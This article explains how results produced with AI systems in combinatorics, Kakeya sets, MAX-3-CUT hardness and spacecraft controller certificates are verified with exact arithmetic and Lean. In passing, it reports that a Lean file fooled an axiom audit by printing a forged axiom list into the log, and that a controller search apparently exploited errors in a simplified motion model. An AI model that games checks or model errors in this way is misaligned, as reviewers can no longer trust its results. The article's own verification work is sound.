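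Software usually approximates eigenvalues, so a value very close to the limit would bring back the problem of tolerances. A checker can avoid this by using the matrix

M = 12I − A² + J,

where I is the identity matrix and every entry of J is 1. All the entries of M are whole numbers. Since each vertex has four edges, A stretches the vector of all ones by 4, and M stretches it by 12 − 16 + 163 = 159. The other eigenvectors can be chosen perpendicular to this one, so J turns them into zero, and M stretches each of them by 12 − λ², where λ is its eigenvalue in A. The graph is therefore a Ramanujan graph exactly when M has no negative eigenvalue. Exact arithmetic can decide this without calculating the eigenvalues themselves.

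The witness proves that an independent set can contain at least 74/163 (45.4%) of the vertices in such a graph. Earlier graphs had reached only 3/7 (42.9%). The witness does not prove that this graph has no larger independent set, and there may be no short proof of that.

Nagda and colleagues then concluded that no fast algorithm can certify that every independent set in a typical random graph with four edges per vertex contains less than 45.4% of the vertices. This result assumes a conjecture by Kunisky and Yu. If somebody disproved the conjecture, the result would lose its support, but the graph and its independent set would remain valid. Nagda and colleagues also proved that a fast algorithm can certify a limit of 45.7%, so the gap is now only 0.3 percentage points.

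### A proof for every prime

A witness is enough to check a claim about one graph, but a construction meant to work at infinitely many sizes needs a general proof. Constructions for the finite-field Kakeya problem, which asks for small sets that contain a line in every direction, needed such a proof.

Georgiev and colleagues gave the most promising programs to Deep Think, a Google AI system that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They asked it for a formula for the size of each set and compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, they also used AlphaProof, a system that writes formal proofs, to turn Deep Think's argument into a complete Lean proof.

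One of the three-dimensional sets works for all primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Let g = (p − 1)/4. The main part of the set contains every point (x, y, z) for which

y + x² + g + z and y + x² + g − z

are both squares modulo p. To find a line in the direction (1, a, b), take the points

(t, at + (a² + b²)/4 − g, bt + ab/2)

for t from 0 to p − 1, where the fractions mean division modulo p. Substituting these points turns the two expressions into (t + (a + b)/2)² and (t + (a − b)/2)². Both are always squares, so the whole line belongs to the set. Two smaller parts, both in the plane x = 0, supply the lines along which x does not change.

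Proving the size is more laborious because the parts overlap. The formula is

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

For p = 5 this gives 53 of the 125 points in the space, and for p = 13 it gives 697 of 2,197. Counting the points directly gives the same numbers. A wrong formula would be unlikely to match several primes exactly, but the matches do not prove that it holds for primes that were not checked. The improvement over earlier work was small, because the best previous bound had the same first two terms and an unspecified remainder of at most a constant times p.

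AlphaProof could formalize such an argument because the counting, though long, was elementary. Every result it needed was already in mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics.

In four dimensions this no longer worked. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, whose number of points modulo p varies irregularly, and it was too difficult for AlphaProof. The comparison with actual sizes also failed, because the proof gave only an estimate:

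p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16, with an error of at most some constant times p^(3/2).

At p = 101, p^(3/2) is about 1,015. Since the constant is unknown, a set could differ from the estimate by 500 or 3,000 points and still be consistent with it. The researchers had to check the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. Formal proof was available only for the simplest argument, which was also the easiest to check by hand.

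The best result may also come from abandoning the evolved candidate. For Nikodym sets, a related problem, AlphaEvolve produced a promising construction from complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces and found a better construction, which they could prove correct by hand.

### Compiling a certificate into a Lean proof

When all the claims in a project have the same form, ordinary software can write the formal proofs. Jain and colleagues built such a *certificate compiler* for their spacecraft controllers. Each controller comes with a function V, and most of the conditions on V require some quadratic expression never to be negative. A simple example is

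2x² + 4xy + 5y² = 2(x + y)² + 3y².

The right side is a sum of squares with positive weights, so it cannot be negative. If the 5 were a 1, the right side would be 2(x + y)² − y², which equals −1 at x = −1, y = 1.

The general method is *LDLᵀ factorization*, which completes the square one variable at a time. If the coefficients are fractions, the weights are too, so the calculation involves no rounding. The checker rejects the design as soon as it finds a zero or negative weight. An expression with a zero weight may still never be negative, so the checker may reject a valid certificate, but it never accepts an invalid one. Except in such borderline cases, the same method would determine whether the matrix M in the Ramanujan example has a negative eigenvalue.

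A successful factorization already contains the proof. The compiler writes the factorization into a Lean file with the exact fractions, and Lean has to confirm only that both sides expand to the same polynomial, that squares are never negative, and that the required inequality follows. Each docking design that received a Lean proof has a file with 19 theorems covering both the speed limit and the docking time.

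A bug in the compiler cannot get a false theorem past Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every step of a proof, but it could produce a true theorem about a spacecraft other than the intended one. The coefficients in the file combine the laws of motion, the time step and the controller, and a reader can't easily see whether the compiler combined them correctly. For each design, Jain and colleagues therefore added a companion proof that states these ingredients separately and derives the file's coefficients from them.

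The last step is to audit the axioms, because a Lean file can declare any statement as an axiom and the placeholder `sorry` lets an unfinished proof compile. The audit lists the axioms that each theorem's proof depends on and accepts only the three standard ones.

The first version of the audit took this list from the log that Lean prints while processing the files. But a file can print its own text into that log, and a file with a supposed proof of "False" passed the audit by printing a forged list. The new version gets the list directly from Lean. The researchers also keep a file with a deliberately false axiom, which every future version of the audit must reject.

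Exact arithmetic was also necessary in less obvious places. A docking design's guaranteed number of steps comes from a formula with logarithms, and in one example floating-point logarithms gave 10,000 steps when the correct answer was 10,001. When the researchers recalculated their published guarantees exactly, none of them changed.

In a third problem, turning a spacecraft to a required orientation, the search used floating-point checks. The researchers rechecked the winner of each run afterwards, and all 158 passed. This confirmed only that V decreases at every step, which would prove little if V could also be negative. A second exact check had to show that V is positive everywhere except at the target.

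Jain and colleagues also tried having LLMs write the proofs. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, completed none of the 11 proofs in 88 calls, even when the prompt included the key identity. The compiler produced all 11. Another coding agent completed two proofs when it received both a plan and the identity. Stronger models might do better, but a template is faster and more reliable when every proof has the same structure. No template exists for a new argument like the Kakeya count.

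### How independent a second check has to be

A second check is most useful if it would catch errors the first one misses. Using separate code removes one common source of error. But if the same person or LLM wrote both checks from the same misunderstanding of the problem, they will give the same wrong answer.

This concern applies to *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for MAX-3-CUT* (Ni, 2026) because an AI system, under Ni's direction, designed and ran the searches, found the arguments and drafted the paper. Its main result is that dividing a graph into three groups with a guarantee of more than 27/29 (about 93.1%) of the largest possible number of edges between groups is NP-hard. The best earlier figure was 16/17 (about 94.1%).

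Readers can check most of the proof themselves. It starts from equations of the form x + y + z = t modulo 3. In work published in 2001, Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations from systems where no assignment satisfies much more than a third of them. Ni replaces each equation with a gadget of the kind described earlier, in which the colours of three vertices represent x, y and z.

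For t = 1 and t = 2, these three vertices form a triangle of edges with weight 1, and an edge of weight 3 joins each of them to a helper vertex. The total weight of the edges between different colours can reach:

- 2 + 9 = 11 if exactly two of the three values are equal;
- 0 + 9 = 9 if all three are equal;
- 3 + 6 = 9 if all three are different.

The sum x + y + z is 0 modulo 3 in the last two cases and not in the first, so the graph detects whether the sum differs from 0.

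For t = 0, Ni uses a graph with 18 edges that AlphaEvolve found for Nagda and colleagues. Its value is 18 if the sum is 0 and 16 otherwise. Ni proved these values again by hand, and a short program could confirm them by checking all 3^9 = 19,683 colourings. This was possible because Nagda and colleagues had published the graph's edges.

Doubling the weights of this graph makes its two values 36 and 32. Every equation then contributes a fixed amount (32 for t = 0 and 9 for t = 1 or 2), plus 2 if the sum equals t, plus another 2 if the sum equals −t. If the three types are equally common and nearly all equations hold, the average is about

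(36 + 11 + 11)/3 = 58/3.

In the other kind of system, the sum equals t in at most about a third of the equations. Reversing the sign of every variable gives another assignment, to which the same limit applies, so the sum equals −t in at most about a third of them too. The average is therefore at most about

(32 + 9 + 9)/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 18.

Dividing 18 by 58/3 gives 27/29. None of these steps requires trusting the AI system, although the result depends on Håstad's theorem.

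Ni also shows that no collection of such graphs, however large, can improve on 27/29 with the same starting equations and the same kind of analysis. The proof uses *linear programming duality*, which combines known inequalities to obtain a limit, because there are infinitely many graphs to enumerate. For example, 2x + y ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 5 add up to 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y can never exceed 3. The certificate is the pair of weights, 1/3 and 1/3, by which the two inequalities are multiplied before they are added. A numerical solver might return 0.33333 and 0.33334, which do not prove exactly this limit, so someone has to convert the weights to fractions. Ni's certificates consist of fractions, and a computer checks them in exact arithmetic.

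This last result is the only one in the paper that depends on a computer check, so a second program is most useful here. Ideally, someone who has not seen the first program would write the second directly from the mathematical statement, in another programming language. Two programs by the same AI system could still catch coding errors, but they could share a misreading of the statement.

Asking AI agents to refute a result can also expose problems. Four such reviews, each with different instructions, found the forged log and the faulty logarithms in Jain and colleagues' project. But a review that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the result is sound, because the reviewing agents may overlook the same things as the system that did the work.

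Errors can also arise when two checks are each correct but test different statements. In Li and colleagues' proofs, Lean checks the logic, while Arb checks the numerical estimates because Lean is slow at long calculations. Each estimate enters Lean as an axiom, and a separate Arb computation has to confirm it. Suppose an axiom states that sin(1/2) > 0.4795, but the matching computation tests whether sin(1/2) > 0.479. The true value is about 0.4794, so Arb correctly confirms its inequality, but Lean's proof then relies on a false axiom, which can make any statement provable.

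These proofs would fail Jain and colleagues' audit because they use more than the three standard axioms. The bounds may well be correct, but accepting them also requires trusting Arb, the match between each axiom and its computation, and some background results that Li and colleagues assume instead of proving in Lean. An LLM agent also runs the final checks and decides whether to accept each change. For a published bound, it is safer to rerun Lean and Arb without the agent, compare each axiom with its computation, and list everything that the proof assumes.

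### When the proof is right and the model is not

Even a flawless formal proof covers only the statement that someone wrote down. Jain and colleagues encountered this limit in their second problem, in which a spacecraft pursues a target that tries to escape by accelerating at up to 0.01 m/s² in any direction. Each controller's certificate gives a *capture radius*, a long-run bound on a combination of the pursuer's distance from the target and their relative speed. The bound holds for every manoeuvre that the target could make.

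During the search, the researchers modelled the motion with *Euler steps* of one second, using the current velocity to update the position and the current thrust to update the velocity. If a craft at rest accelerates at 0.9 m/s², it therefore doesn't move during the first second in the model, whereas a real craft would move 0.45 metres. A *zero-order hold* model includes this movement by assuming that the thrusters keep the same setting for the whole second.

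Twelve finished pursuit controllers all still had a guarantee when rechecked with the second model, but their ranking changed. The capture radii of the six controllers that had led grew by factors of 2.9 to 4.7, while those of the other six grew by factors of 1.04 to 1.55. The smallest radius had been 0.0286, so the six former leaders now have radii of at least about 0.083. A controller from a simple grid search started at 0.0339 and now has a radius of at most about 0.053.

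Part of this change comes from the certificates, which the search had shaped for Euler steps. But the order also reversed in simulations that did not use the certificates. Near the end of these simulations, the six former leaders' largest distances from the target ranged from 0.029 to 0.043, while the others stayed within 0.024.

Controllers from the three best LLMs also used more thrust. Their peak accelerations were typically 0.86 to 0.92 m/s², compared with 0.47 to 0.51 m/s² for controllers from random mutation, a standard optimizer and the weakest LLM. Euler steps ignore the distance a craft covers while its thrusters change its speed, so they may have made strong thrust look better than it is. If so, the search exploited an error in the model, much as other searches exploit errors in an evaluator. The companion proofs could not reveal this because they check each certificate against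 the chosen model, not a real spacecraft.

Frozen finalists are therefore worth rechecking under other assumptions before one is recommended. The docking controllers were more robust to such changes than the leading pursuit controllers. Under the zero-order hold model, their guaranteed docking times changed by factors of only 0.78 to 1.08. When the researchers limited the thrusters to 0.2 m/s², they could still certify 11 of 12 docking controllers. Separately, all 24 docking and pursuit controllers tolerated small measurement errors. But no theorem covers limited thrust and measurement errors together, or what happens between one second and the next.
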